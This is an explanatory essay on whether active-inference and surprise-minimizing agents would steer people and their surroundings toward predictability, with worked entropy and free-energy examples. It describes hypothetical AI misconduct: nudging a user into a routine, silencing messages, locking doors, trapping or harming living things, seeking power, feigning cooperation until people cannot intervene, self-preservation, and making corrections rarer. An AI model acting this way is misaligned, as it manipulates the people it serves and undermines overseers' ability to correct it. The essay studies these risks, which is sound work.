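# Would agents that minimize prediction error make people and their surroundings more predictable?

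## What surprise-minimizing agents are built to do

A surprise-minimizing agent is an artificial agent that chooses its actions partly so that its observations will match its predictions. "Surprise" here means how improbable an observation was, given the agent's own model. The best-known designs come from active inference, a theory the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced to explain how brains perceive and act. Engineers now also apply it to robots and software. Other designs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

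An agent like this can reduce prediction error by improving its predictions or by changing its surroundings to match them. People do the second all the time. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cities, where homes, water, gas and electricity keep cold, heat and storms from disrupting daily life.

When an agent works on behalf of someone, its principal, that person is part of what it observes. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) propose interactive systems that use active inference and treat the user as part of the system's environment. Such a system could in principle lower its surprise by making its user easier to predict. Whether it would do so depends largely on exactly what it minimizes, which varies between designs.

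### Surprise and entropy

A software assistant in someone's home might predict which of four activities the person will choose each evening (a film, a book, a walk or a visit to friends). The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the assistant's model gave it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A certain outcome has no surprise, one with probability 0.5 has 1 bit, one with probability 0.25 has 2 bits, and one with probability 0.01 has 6.64 bits.

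McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, warn against confusing this quantity with the feeling of surprise. If the assistant gives each activity a probability of 0.25, the quantity is 2 bits every evening, even when nobody feels surprised.

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution under a correct model of it. Low entropy means easy to predict. Here are two ways the person's evenings might go:

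| | Film | Book | Walk | Friends | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| Nudged into a routine | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits |

In the routine, the film comes up on 97 evenings in a hundred and carries 0.044 bits of surprise, while each of the other three options comes up on one evening in a hundred and carries 6.64 bits. The average surprise is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits.

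Average surprise equals entropy only under a correct model. If the person has settled into the routine but the assistant still gives each activity a probability of 0.25, its average surprise is 2 bits an evening instead of 0.24. The extra 1.76 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are the same. Average surprise is always the sum of the entropy of what actually happens and the divergence between that and the model. A better model can remove the divergence but not the entropy, so an agent that has already learned all there is to learn can lower its average surprise only by changing what happens.

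### Free energy, and the two ways to lower it

Most agents don't observe everything that matters to them. The assistant sees which activity the person picks and has to infer the rest, such as whether the person is tired. A generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how such hidden states produce its observations. The model is distinct from the real process that produces those observations, and usually much coarser.

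Say the assistant's model has the person tired on half of all evenings, and gives a tired person a 0.4 chance of choosing the film and a rested person a 0.1 chance. Averaged over both states, the film has probability 0.25 and surprise 2 bits. That sum was easy because there were two hidden states. A realistic model has far too many to add up, so the agent can't compute its surprise directly. What it can compute is variational free energy, which depends on the generative model and on the agent's current guess about the hidden state:

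variational free energy = surprise + divergence of the agent's guess from the correct inference

A divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. An agent can lower it by improving its guess or by lowering the surprise. In the example, an assistant that sees the film go on and keeps its even guess about tiredness has a free energy of 2.32 bits. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, puts the chance of "tired" at 0.8. Once the assistant adopts that figure, its free energy drops to 2 bits, which equals the surprise, and no further thinking about this evening will lower it.

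Under the theory, as *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes it, an agent lowers free energy through perception, learning and action. Perception and learning change the agent. Perception revises its beliefs about the current situation, as when the assistant moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Learning revises the model's parameters. After a month of films, the assistant gives the film a higher probability, and the next one surprises it less. Action changes the world, and so changes what the agent observes. For example, the assistant might have a film cued up when the person sits down.

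When an agent's prediction doesn't match the world, the formula doesn't determine which of the two should change. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with an arm that fails to move left. Intuitively, the agent should revise its prediction if it had only predicted the movement, but push harder if it had intended it. Active inference treats predictions and intentions the same way formally, and McGregor and colleagues suggest the word "expectance" to cover both. On their reading, the agent always adjusts itself and the world at the same time, and predictions and intentions differ mainly in which of the two changes more. This difference matters a lot for an assistant whose expectances are about a person, because the assistant might change the person more than it changes itself.

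### Prior preferences and expected free energy

An agent that always revised its expectations to fit events would have no goals. Active inference supplies goals by building in some expectations, called prior preferences. These are prior beliefs, expressed as a probability distribution over outcomes, that give high probability to the outcomes the agent is supposed to bring about. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* gives the example of a woman at home who does not expect to find an intruder in her kitchen, so she locks the door. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) define the value of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability under these preferences.

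This gives "surprise" a second meaning. Under the generative model, surprise measures how badly the agent predicted an outcome, while under the prior preferences it measures how unwelcome the outcome is. As Murray-Smith and colleagues remark, a person is "surprised" in the second sense to find their body temperature at 35°C. Someone with a long illness may predict their temperature tomorrow very accurately and still find it surprising in this sense.

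Planning needs one more quantity. As *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) explains, an agent cannot minimize the surprise of observations that have not yet occurred, so it ranks its possible plans by expected free energy, written G. Lower is better. There are two ways of writing it:

G = risk + ambiguity

G = expected surprise under the preferences − epistemic value

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts a plan will bring and the outcomes it prefers. It is zero only when the plan would produce the preferred outcomes in the preferred proportions. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the tendency to avoid ambiguity with a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can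 see whether the keys are there.

In the second version, the expected surprise is how unwelcome the plan's outcomes would be on average. Epistemic value is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to shift its beliefs about hidden states. Walking closer to a sign to read it has epistemic value, and so does switching on the light before searching a room. Both examples come from *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026), which also includes a numerical case in which a sensor gets noisier as the agent moves away from its starting point. In that case, staying put gives roughly three times as much information as moving two units away.

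Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) prove in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* that the two versions always give the same number. Expected surprise under the preferences equals risk plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, by the same split used two sections earlier. Epistemic value equals that entropy minus ambiguity. Subtracting epistemic value from expected surprise cancels the entropy, leaving risk plus ambiguity. G therefore contains no separate penalty for varied outcomes. Variety raises G only where it conflicts with the preferences or comes from observations that would stay noisy whatever the agent knew.

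In a simple example of the calculation, the assistant's task is to find out whether the person is tired. It assigns each possibility a probability of one half and has no preference between the two answers. It can ask the person (who answers truthfully), read a wristband that is right 90% of the time, or toss a coin. All figures are in bits.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected surprise | Epistemic value | G |
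| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the wristband | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is equally hard to predict under all three plans. Asking scores best because the person's answer, unlike the coin's, gives information about the person.

When the agent prefers some outcomes to others, the terms of G compete. In a worked example by van Oostrum and colleagues, an agent starts at the center of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other. It doesn't know which arm has the reward, and it can't leave an arm once it has entered. Another location holds only a cue that reveals the rewarded arm. The agent draws its plan at random, and plans with lower G are more likely to be drawn. When plans are grouped by their first move, the probability is about 0.30 for going to the cue, about 0.27 for each arm,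 and 0.15 for staying at the center. Once the agent has read the cue, it has nothing left to learn, so epistemic value falls to zero and the rewarded arm becomes the most likely choice.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, says that minimizing G tends to favor actions that make outcomes predictable, subject to keeping risk low. That is a fair description, though "predictable" here means predictable given the hidden state, so an active inference agent can still choose to look at something when it cannot guess what it will see.

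Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy is not a bound on surprise, according to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022). Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that epistemic value does not follow directly from extending free energy minimization into the future.

### Agents with no fixed preferences

The source of the prior preferences varies. Van Oostrum and colleagues treat them as given to the agent and keep them separate from its generative model. Kiefer also describes this option, but he considers a second one more principled, in which the preferences are the model's own overall distribution over observations. The agent then prefers whatever is normal under its model. If the model also learns from experience, the agent's preferences can change with it.

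Some surprise-minimizing agents are not active inference agents at all, and have nothing in them but this second kind of standard. The main case is SMiRL, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At each step the agent does the following:

- It observes the state it is in.
- It receives as its reward the logarithm of the probability that its model gave to that state, which is the surprise with the sign reversed.
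- It refits the model to all the states it has visited so far in the episode, including the new one.

A surprise-minimizing agent gets more reward in more familiar states, and nothing else about a state affects its reward. It gets no extra reward for gaining information (epistemic value). Berseth and colleagues trained such agents on video games and simulated robots using only this reward.

An action now changes both the state and, by adding to the agent's history, the model used to measure how surprising later states are. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the model's current parameters to the part of the agent that picks actions, so that it can learn to choose actions that raise surprise now but reduce it later. Their example is a robot exposed to changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, so its surprise rises for a while. Inside the finished shelter,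 every day is much like the last, so the model learns to predict these days and surprise stays low.

They also show that the agent's average surprise is at least as large as the entropy of the states it visits, and equal to it when its model fits. Since the agent keeps refitting the model, the way to score high in the long run is to keep that entropy low.

### Why the routine scores better

An agent like that, put in charge of the evenings, can leave the person alone or nudge them towards the film with suggestions and trailers. This example assumes that the nudges work and carry no penalty, and that the person's free choices follow no hidden pattern. (If the person always took a walk on Tuesdays, for example, the agent could lower its surprise by learning that.) When the person is left alone, a well-fitted model has an average surprise of 2 bits an evening, which no further learning can reduce.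 In the routine, the average is 0.24 bits, so an agent scored only on surprise ranks the routine first.

The advantage of nudging takes time to appear. Suppose the assistant uses the simplest kind of adaptive model, which starts with a count of one for each of the four activities, adds one to an activity's count each time the person does it, and predicts each activity in proportion to its count. On the first evening, each activity has probability 0.25, so the assistant's surprise is 2 bits whatever the person does, and it gains nothing from a nudge. Over thirty evenings, its total surprise is about 65 bits if the person picks the activities 8, 8, 7 and 7 times, but about 17 bits if the person watches a film on 29 evenings and does something else once.

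The agent has an incentive to interfere only if its model adapts to whatever the person does and the agent plans far enough ahead to benefit. If the model kept assigning a probability of 0.25 to each activity, the agent's surprise would be 2 bits every evening under either plan, so it would have no reason to interfere. An agent that started with those probabilities and looked only one evening ahead would have no reason to interfere either.

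The score also doesn't depend on whether the person likes films. Someone who wanted more regular evenings might be glad of the routine, and someone who used to see friends once or twice a week might be lonely, but the agent gets 0.24 bits in both cases. If the person went back to choosing evenly among the four after the model had learned the routine, the assistant's surprise would be about 5 bits an evening until its model caught up, two and a half times what it was for the same behavior before the nudging began.

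## The case that they would simplify the world and the people in it

The assistant that steers someone into watching a film every evening illustrates a broader worry that capable surprise-minimizing agents might simplify their surroundings, including the people in them. Critics of surprise-based theories of the brain had already raised a similar puzzle.

### The dark-room problem

If brains minimize surprise, why don't animals find a dark, unchanging room and stay there? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. *The Problems with Prediction* sets out a critic's reasoning. If all action serves to minimize surprise, an ideal agent should look for a place where nothing unexpected happens, and a place with no stimuli seems to fit best. But an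 animal that settled there would have no food or mates and would die without offspring. Animals don't behave like this, so the critic concludes that something other than surprise minimization must drive what they do.

*The Problems with Prediction* separates three complaints. The first is that the theory seems to predict that animals would avoid stimuli in general. The second is that minimizing surprise seems too weak a motive to produce play and exploration. The third concerns the usual reply, that each species has built-in expectations that suit its way of life. A theorist who can always add another expectation can fit any behavior, which leaves the theory with no empirical content.

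Defenders of the theory mostly reply that surprise is relative to a model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in a dark room, although a bat might. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark-room problem a misapprehension. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer a recent version of it by pointing out that these agents also act to gain information.

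Both sides of that debate agree that animals don't sit in dark rooms, but nobody has a similar observation about machines. A machine might sit in one, because it doesn't have to forage or reproduce and its designers may not have given it the expectations that keep an animal out.

### From hiding to taking control

A dark room suits an agent that can't do much about the rest of the world. An agent that can't stop unpredictable traffic, for example, can go somewhere quiet. A more powerful agent can change what is outside the room, and it may have reason to, because someone can open the door or cut the power. Hiding also doesn't help an agent whose score includes its uncertainty about things it can't see.

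Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, make this last point with an agent outdoors in changeable weather, near a goat that wanders out of view. They compare three things the agent might minimize:

- If it minimizes the entropy of its next observation, it goes wherever little changes.
- If it minimizes the entropy of its current beliefs, it finds the goat and watches it, but it doesn't resist changes that it can predict.
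- If it minimizes the entropy of all the states it believes the world has passed through, it also tries to stop things from changing. It builds a fence around the goat and a house to keep out the weather.

A simpler example shows the difference numerically. A dog picks one of four rooms at random every hour, and a household robot has one camera. All figures are in bits.

| What the robot does | Entropy of its next observation | Uncertainty about where the dog is now | Entropy of the dog's locations over time |
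| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces a blank wall | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows the dog with the camera | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuts the dog in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot scored only on predicting its next camera observation has no reason to shut a dog in, because it can do just as well by watching a blank wall. If it is scored instead on its current uncertainty about where the dog is, it can follow the dog. But with two dogs in different rooms, one camera can't follow both, and the robot can only eliminate its uncertainty by shutting them in. So an agent can have a reason to control its surroundings even when it is scored only on knowing where things are.

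### The argument in steps

The strongest version of the worry about people has four premises:

1. A surprise-minimizing agent can lower its surprise by changing the world as well as by improving its model.
2. For a capable agent, changing the world is often cheaper than learning to predict it, or keeps surprise low for longer.
3. People are among the hardest things in the agent's surroundings to predict, and the agent can influence them.
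4. Nothing else in the agent's objective, and no outside safeguard, outweighs what it would gain by influencing them.

If all four are true, the agent reduces its prediction error by making people more predictable, and the better it is at planning, the more likely it is to find ways to do so.

Few people would dispute that an agent can lower surprise by acting. This assumes that the agent's outputs affect what it later observes and that its score reflects those effects. Both assumptions clearly hold for a robot, but much less clearly for a system that only makes forecasts, where they depend on how its developers train it.

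The premise that interfering is worth the added surprise is more doubtful. Suppose that getting the person into the film routine adds 20 bits of surprise for the home assistant while the habit forms. The routine then saves 1.76 bits an evening, so the total saving exceeds the added surprise by the twelfth evening. An assistant that plans a week ahead would leave the person alone, while one that plans a year ahead would establish the routine and save about 620 bits overall. But if the person's choices follow a pattern, the assistant may be able to learn it in a few weeks and get the same saving without interfering.

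A more capable agent is better at influencing people but also better at predicting them, and an agent that already predicts someone's evenings almost perfectly gains very little by simplifying those evenings. The argument holds only if people still often surprise the agent after it has learned what it can. People who reply that these agents seek information are disputing this premise, because an agent that learns by watching people has a reason to leave them as they are, at least for a while.

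How much of an agent's surprise comes from people depends on its job. A home assistant might have to predict whether the washing machine will break down (a 1% chance), whether it will rain (25%) and which of four equally likely activities the person will choose. These have entropies of about 0.08, 0.81 and 2 bits, so the person accounts for more than two thirds of the total, and the assistant can't do anything about the rain. But people can object to being steered, and someone who notices the steering may become harder to predict. People can also tell the assistant their plans. A truthful answer to "What are you doing tonight?" removes all 2 bits without changing the person's evening. Those who regard mutual predictability as ordinary and useful can naturally raise this objection, since people already keep timetables and make promises for each other's benefit. They can also accept the whole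 argument and deny that a more regular person is worse off.

Most of the disagreement is about whether anything outweighs what the agent gains by making people more predictable. In the podcast interview *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, says that an active inference system with no built-in preferences "would basically try to make its environment more predictable" after exploring a bit to learn where its inputs come from. Animals avoid this because evolution gave them prior preferences that experience doesn't revise, such as one for a normal body temperature. An artificial agent has only the fixed preferences that its designers supply. One reply is therefore that everything depends on what those preferences are. If designers give the agent a strong enough preference for people to live varied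 lives, it will score routine lives as worse.

### Five ways to make things predictable

An agent that acts on its surroundings to reduce surprise has at least five routes:

- **Avoid.** The agent keeps away from what varies. A delivery robot takes a longer route so that it doesn't pass a playground.
- **Shield.** It puts a barrier between the source of variation and whatever it is trying to predict. A home assistant silences messages from friends, because invitations upset the evening's plan.
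- **Fix in place.** It stops things from moving or changing. A robot in a care home locks the doors so that residents stay where it expects them to be.
- **Remove.** It gets rid of the source. A garden robot kills the foxes that keep crossing its path.
- **Persuade.** It changes what people want. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a forum post, gives the example of an assistant that has to guess its user's tastes, and improves its results by narrowing them until the user always asks for a burger and fries.

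People do all of these things for good reasons too. A parent locks a door to keep a toddler off the street, and a doctor persuades a patient to take a pill at the same time every day. Avoidance affects other people the least, but a robot that avoids people isn't much use to them. Persuasion may be harder to notice than a locked door, because the person who orders the burger really wants it by then. By the post's test, such a change is legitimate if the person was able to direct it and correct its course.

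A commenter on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* argues that systems can influence people without making them more predictable. According to the commenter, most recommender systems choose the item that someone is most likely to engage with right now, and clickbait that gets a click today may make that person less predictable later. The post's author agrees that the pressure toward predictability comes partly from the firms that use these systems, because predictable customers are profitable. The objection is weaker against surprise-minimizing agents that plan ahead, because their objective directly rewards later predictability, whether or not a firm wants it.

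People can also be predictable without being monotonous. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. It equals the variety of outcomes the agent can reach minus the uncertainty that remains once it has chosen an action. Suppose the assistant recommends one of the four activities each evening, choosing each equally often. If the person ignores the recommendations and chooses freely, the assistant's empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If the person always follows them, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The obedient person's evenings are as varied as before, but an assistant that takes its own recommendation into account can always predict them. An agent of this kind would gain from making people compliant, and someone who checked only whether their lives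 were still varied wouldn't notice the problem.

### Warnings about living things and power

Rhinehart and colleagues, who built such an agent, give the most direct warning. They trained agents in simulated rooms and video games to reduce their uncertainty by finding and controlling moving objects. When discussing unwise uses of the method, they say that several robots sharing an environment would probably learn to trap or disable one another, since each is uncertain about what the others will do. Without safeguards, they add, an agent among living things "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimates that cooperating with them would better avoid future uncertainty. This is a conjecture, as their environments contained no living things. The exception matters because people can tell an agent what will happen next, and they have little reason to do so if it has trapped them.

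In their entirely theoretical paper *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) reach a related conclusion about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that needs far too much computation to build. They argue that its planning amounts to minimizing expected free energy. Such an agent is usually expected to seek power because power helps it get reward. They argue that it would also seek power to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even when power brought no immediate reward. They warn that this can lead to manipulation if the agent's goals conflict with people's interests.

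The forum post *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* makes a similar connection using a chess game between Alice and Bob. If Bob has *n* two-way choices that Alice can't predict, the game can branch into 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten choices. Alice gains power, in the post's sense, as that number falls, and she could lower it by reading Bob's mind or by limiting the influence of his choices. Mind-reading leaves all his moves open, but the second method simplifies Bob by reducing his options, as when Alice puts him in check with only one legal reply.

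The post also suggests that an AI can make the future more predictable for itself by deceiving people. A commenter objects that when agents meet repeatedly and can all benefit, honesty is the best strategy, partly because liars tend to get caught. The author replies that an AI might pretend to cooperate until people could no longer stop it.

Several of these arguments are versions of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In active inference, an agent can lower its expected free energy over a long future by planning more accurately, by becoming better able to carry out its plans, or by placing itself in predictable surroundings that it prefers. Almost any set of preferences would give it some reason to do these things. Kapelko assigns each of a list of commonly proposed instrumental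 goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference, for example, come under empowerment. But Kapelko admits that the underlying definition of agency has rather weak formal grounds and that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals, so the match is suggestive at most.

### Language models that read their own effects

A language model might seem exempt, since its basic training only rewards it for predicting text. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that its outputs are actions all the same. People publish what it writes and carry out plans it gives them, and some of the results end up in the text that later models learn from. They describe three ways for developers to close this loop, from slowest to fastest:

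- training new models on web text that older models wrote
- fine-tuning a model on its conversations with users
- updating a model continuously from users' responses

"Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents" expects models to get better at recognizing their own effects as the feedback loop between their actions and what they observe tightens. It says they might also develop a drive to change the world purely from minimizing prediction error.

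*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum version of the argument, describes how this could start. A model comes up with a good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation, and some repeat it in papers and blogs. The next training run includes that text, which reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. Similarly, heavy use of one model in education could lead people everywhere to think with similar concepts. The post calls its predictions speculative and says that none of this requires the model to want anything.

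The classroom example is probably the most plausible form of simplification by a language model, since it needs no manipulation and the explanation may help each student. It isn't yet a case of a model choosing to simplify people, though, because each training run rewards the model for predicting text that already exists, whether or not an earlier model caused that text.

### The same drive as a safety feature

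Some researchers count the drive to minimize surprise as an advantage. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes agents that hold their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language, which people can read, and that choose actions by active inference. Wen argues that the drive acts as a "natural" form of risk aversion and helps agents cope when conditions change. Wen also expects it to promote corrigibility, or acceptance of correction. By contrast, agents that maximize a reward may exploit flaws in how their designers specified the reward or explore in dangerous ways.

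This is partly right, because an agent that dislikes unfamiliar states is less likely to try something drastic. But what counts as unfamiliar depends on the agent's experience and preferences, and a situation can be familiar to the agent and bad for the people in it. Corrigibility is also less secure than Wen's proposal suggests. Someone who corrects the agent surprises it, and the agent could reduce that surprise by learning what the person wants or by making corrections rarer. Wen's argument depends on the agent learning what the person wants, but the drive to minimize surprise doesn't by itself favor that option.

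Wen expects these agents to converge on instrumental goals, including self-preservation. As constraints, Wen proposes requiring agents to state their instrumental goals in readable language, as extensions of their core preferences, and letting people audit the agents' records. Wen calls these predictions hypothetical and recommends that researchers watch for survival strategies among agents due for replacement.

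*Normative active inference* (2025) is also optimistic. It reports that low confidence makes its agents vigilant, which helps them act appropriately in context, and it recommends building in normative "guardrails" without limiting what agents can do. But if the vigilance comes from uncertainty, an agent that had made its surroundings very regular would have less reason to be vigilant. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves guarantees about learning and performance for agents that minimize expected free energy, but warns users against reading these guarantees as "blanket safety assurances".

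*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for robots and other physical agents that combines two kinds of preferred state. One kind preserves the agent's integrity, and examples include protecting humans and avoiding crashes. The other consists of situations that experience has made familiar. The two will often agree, but suppose a man who has spent every evening at home for years starts going out dancing. He is in no danger, so the robot has no reason to interfere for his protection, but its preference for familiar situations gives it one.

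## The reply that these agents seek information

Defenders of active inference argue that such agents have a reason not to make people more predictable. An agent that minimizes expected free energy improves its score by making observations that resolve its uncertainty, so it has a reason to investigate what it doesn't yet understand. Someone who does something different every evening gives the agent more to learn from than someone with a routine, and the agent would lose that information if it nudged the first person into a routine.

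This argument was first made about the dark room. Seth and colleagues say that an agent minimizing its prediction error over a long period has to learn about the world first. Leaving the room raises its prediction error for a while, but what it learns outside helps it predict better later, so it has to be "a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present".

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, distinguish an agent's curiosity about the current situation ("is there milk in my tea?") from its curiosity about how the world works ("what does milky tea taste like?"). A home assistant could be unsure both whether the person is tired tonight and what this person tends to do when tired. Watching the person choose freely can help it learn both.

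In the dark-room argument, though, curiosity is a means of lowering surprise later. An agent that explores only for this reason would stop exploring once simplifying people became an easier way to predict them than learning about them. The system without built-in preferences that Kulveit describes would behave roughly this way. The reply is stronger for agents whose objective rewards information whether or not it lowers surprise later, as expected free energy does.

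### The four activities again

Suppose the home assistant's designers gave it a mild preference for films, with a probability of 0.4 for films and 0.2 for each of the other three activities. If left alone, the person still divides their evenings evenly among the four activities. The routine is still 97% films.

The assistant ranks the two plans by G, the expected surprise under its preferences minus the epistemic value. Under these preferences, a film carries 1.32 bits of surprise (−log₂ 0.4) and anything else carries 2.32 bits (−log₂ 0.2). The expected surprise is then:

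- left alone: 0.25 × 1.32 + 0.75 × 2.32 = 2.07 bits
- routine: 0.97 × 1.32 + 0.03 × 2.32 = 1.35 bits

The epistemic value depends on how the assistant's model explains the person's choices. Suppose the model includes a hidden mood with four possible values, each of which always leads to its own activity. Seeing the activity then reveals the mood, so the epistemic value is the full entropy of the activities. That is 2 bits when the person is left alone and, if the nudges work by changing the mood itself, 0.24 bits in the routine. If the model instead has no hidden mood and represents each choice as a die roll, seeing the activity reveals nothing else, so the epistemic value is zero.

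| Assistant's model | Plan | Expected surprise | Epistemic value | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices reveal a mood | Leave alone | 2.07 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Choices reveal a mood | Routine | 1.35 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| Choices are noise | Leave alone | 2.07 | 0 | 2.07 |
| Choices are noise | Routine | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |

Adding risk and ambiguity gives the same totals and shows why the ranking flips. Under both models, the risk is 0.07 bits for the free evenings, which are close to the preferred proportions, and 1.11 bits for the routine, which has far more films than the assistant prefers. If choices reveal a mood, there is no ambiguity, so the free evenings rank first because their risk is lower. If choices are noise, all of their entropy counts as ambiguity, which is 2 bits for the free evenings and 0.24 bits for the routine. This difference outweighs the difference in risk, so the routine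 ranks first.

The person's behavior and the assistant's preferences are the same in both cases. Information-seeking protects only the variety that the agent models as informative. In this example, leaving the person alone adds 0.72 bits of expected surprise and provides up to 1.76 bits more information, so the assistant leaves the person alone if it treats more than about 41% of the variation as informative.

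Even then, the agent may sometimes pick the routine. If it draws its plan at random, with probabilities proportional to 2⁻ᴳ, it does so about a third of the time when choices reveal a mood.

### People as noisy televisions

Curious agents have a related problem. An agent rewarded for finding things it can't predict may get stuck in front of a television showing random images, because it never learns to predict them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as a classic failure of curiosity, and distinguishes uncertainty that more experience could remove from randomness that would remain however much data the agent had.

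An agent that minimizes G avoids this trap if it recognizes the images as noise, because noise has no epistemic value and adds ambiguity. But if the agent can't find any pattern in a person's choices, it has the same reason to avoid or quiet the person as to turn off the television.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a gamble. If an agent knows that the chance of winning is exactly 50%, the uncertainty tends to deter it, but if it doesn't know the odds, the gamble attracts it because it can learn what they are.

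Corva proves a more general version for agents whose models are linear with bell-shaped noise. Whether such an agent can be curious depends on how it models the noise in its sensors, not on its objective. If it assumes the noise is the same everywhere, it learns the same amount from every action, so epistemic value gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. Two home assistants with the same objective but different noise models could therefore treat the same person quite differently.

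People usually have reasons for what they do, but an agent's model may leave those reasons out. If someone visits friends after a bad day at work, the visit would look random to an assistant whose model doesn't include their job. A more capable agent would probably have a richer model and learn more from people's behavior, which supports the reply. However, it might also predict the visit, and then it would learn little from observing it.

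### Does curiosity follow from minimizing surprise?

Seth and colleagues write that the epistemic terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics. But three of the four also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which argues that the epistemic term is there because of how expected free energy is defined.

In that paper, Millidge and colleagues ask what variational free energy would become if one simply extended it into the future. They require the result to measure the divergence between the agent's inferences and its generative model, and to be an upper bound on future surprise. The quantity that meets both conditions, which they call the free energy of the future, penalizes information gain. An agent that minimized it would pursue its preferred outcomes while exploring as little as possible. Ordinary free energy also penalizes an agent for moving its beliefs far from where they started.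 Millidge and colleagues show that G is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain.

They also propose a replacement for G, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. It has the same epistemic term as G but no penalty for ambiguity. The three objectives give these scores for the evenings, where lower is better:

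| Objective | Mood: leave alone | Mood: routine | Noise: leave alone | Noise: routine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free energy of the future | 2.07 | 1.35 | 2.07 | 1.35 |
| Expected free energy (G) | 0.07 | 1.11 | 2.07 | 1.35 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

An agent using the free energy of the future chooses the routine under either model of the person. An agent using the free energy of the expected future leaves the person alone under either model, because in this example its score is just the risk. It would therefore protect variety only to the extent that its preferences are varied.

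Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, also criticizes the usual derivation of G. It relies on two approximations: that the agent's inferences from its observations are accurate, and that those observations don't change its beliefs about hidden states. If both were exactly true, observations would carry no information about hidden states, and the epistemic value would be zero. Without these approximations, Kenny gets a quantity that adds the entropy of the predicted observations to a divergence between predicted and expected states. Varied observations then count against a plan, so the agent again chooses the routine. Kenny proposes minimizing the divergence alone, which makes expected free energy unnecessary.

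Others have tried to justify G better. Da Costa and colleagues derive it by assuming that an agent responds deterministically to its environment when the environment is described in enough detail. The lower the G of a course of action, the more likely such an agent is to take it. But they define the agent's preferences as the courses of events that are probable given its history. They also say that any reinforcement learning algorithm that satisfies their assumptions can in theory be rewritten as active inference. A description that broad doesn't rule out an agent that makes people predictable. Kiefer starts from empowerment and derives both a drive to reduce ambiguity and a drive for control, so on this account curious agents also seek control, which is partly what the worry is about.

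A more recent approach keeps ordinary variational free energy and changes the agent's generative model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) add three factors to the model, called epistemic priors. One favors plans that lead to varied states, another favors states in which observations are easy to predict, and the third favors observations from which the agent can learn about its model's parameters. Minimizing the free energy of the enlarged model then amounts to minimizing the average G of the agent's plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) gave a first version of this theorem, and the 2026 paper, which has the same title, refined and tested it.

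In their experiments with a T-shaped maze, the agent with these priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes, about as often as guessing would. The priors made no difference in a larger task with a key and a locked door, where one of the versions without them also succeeded 89% of the time. There, the agent came across the information it needed while moving around.

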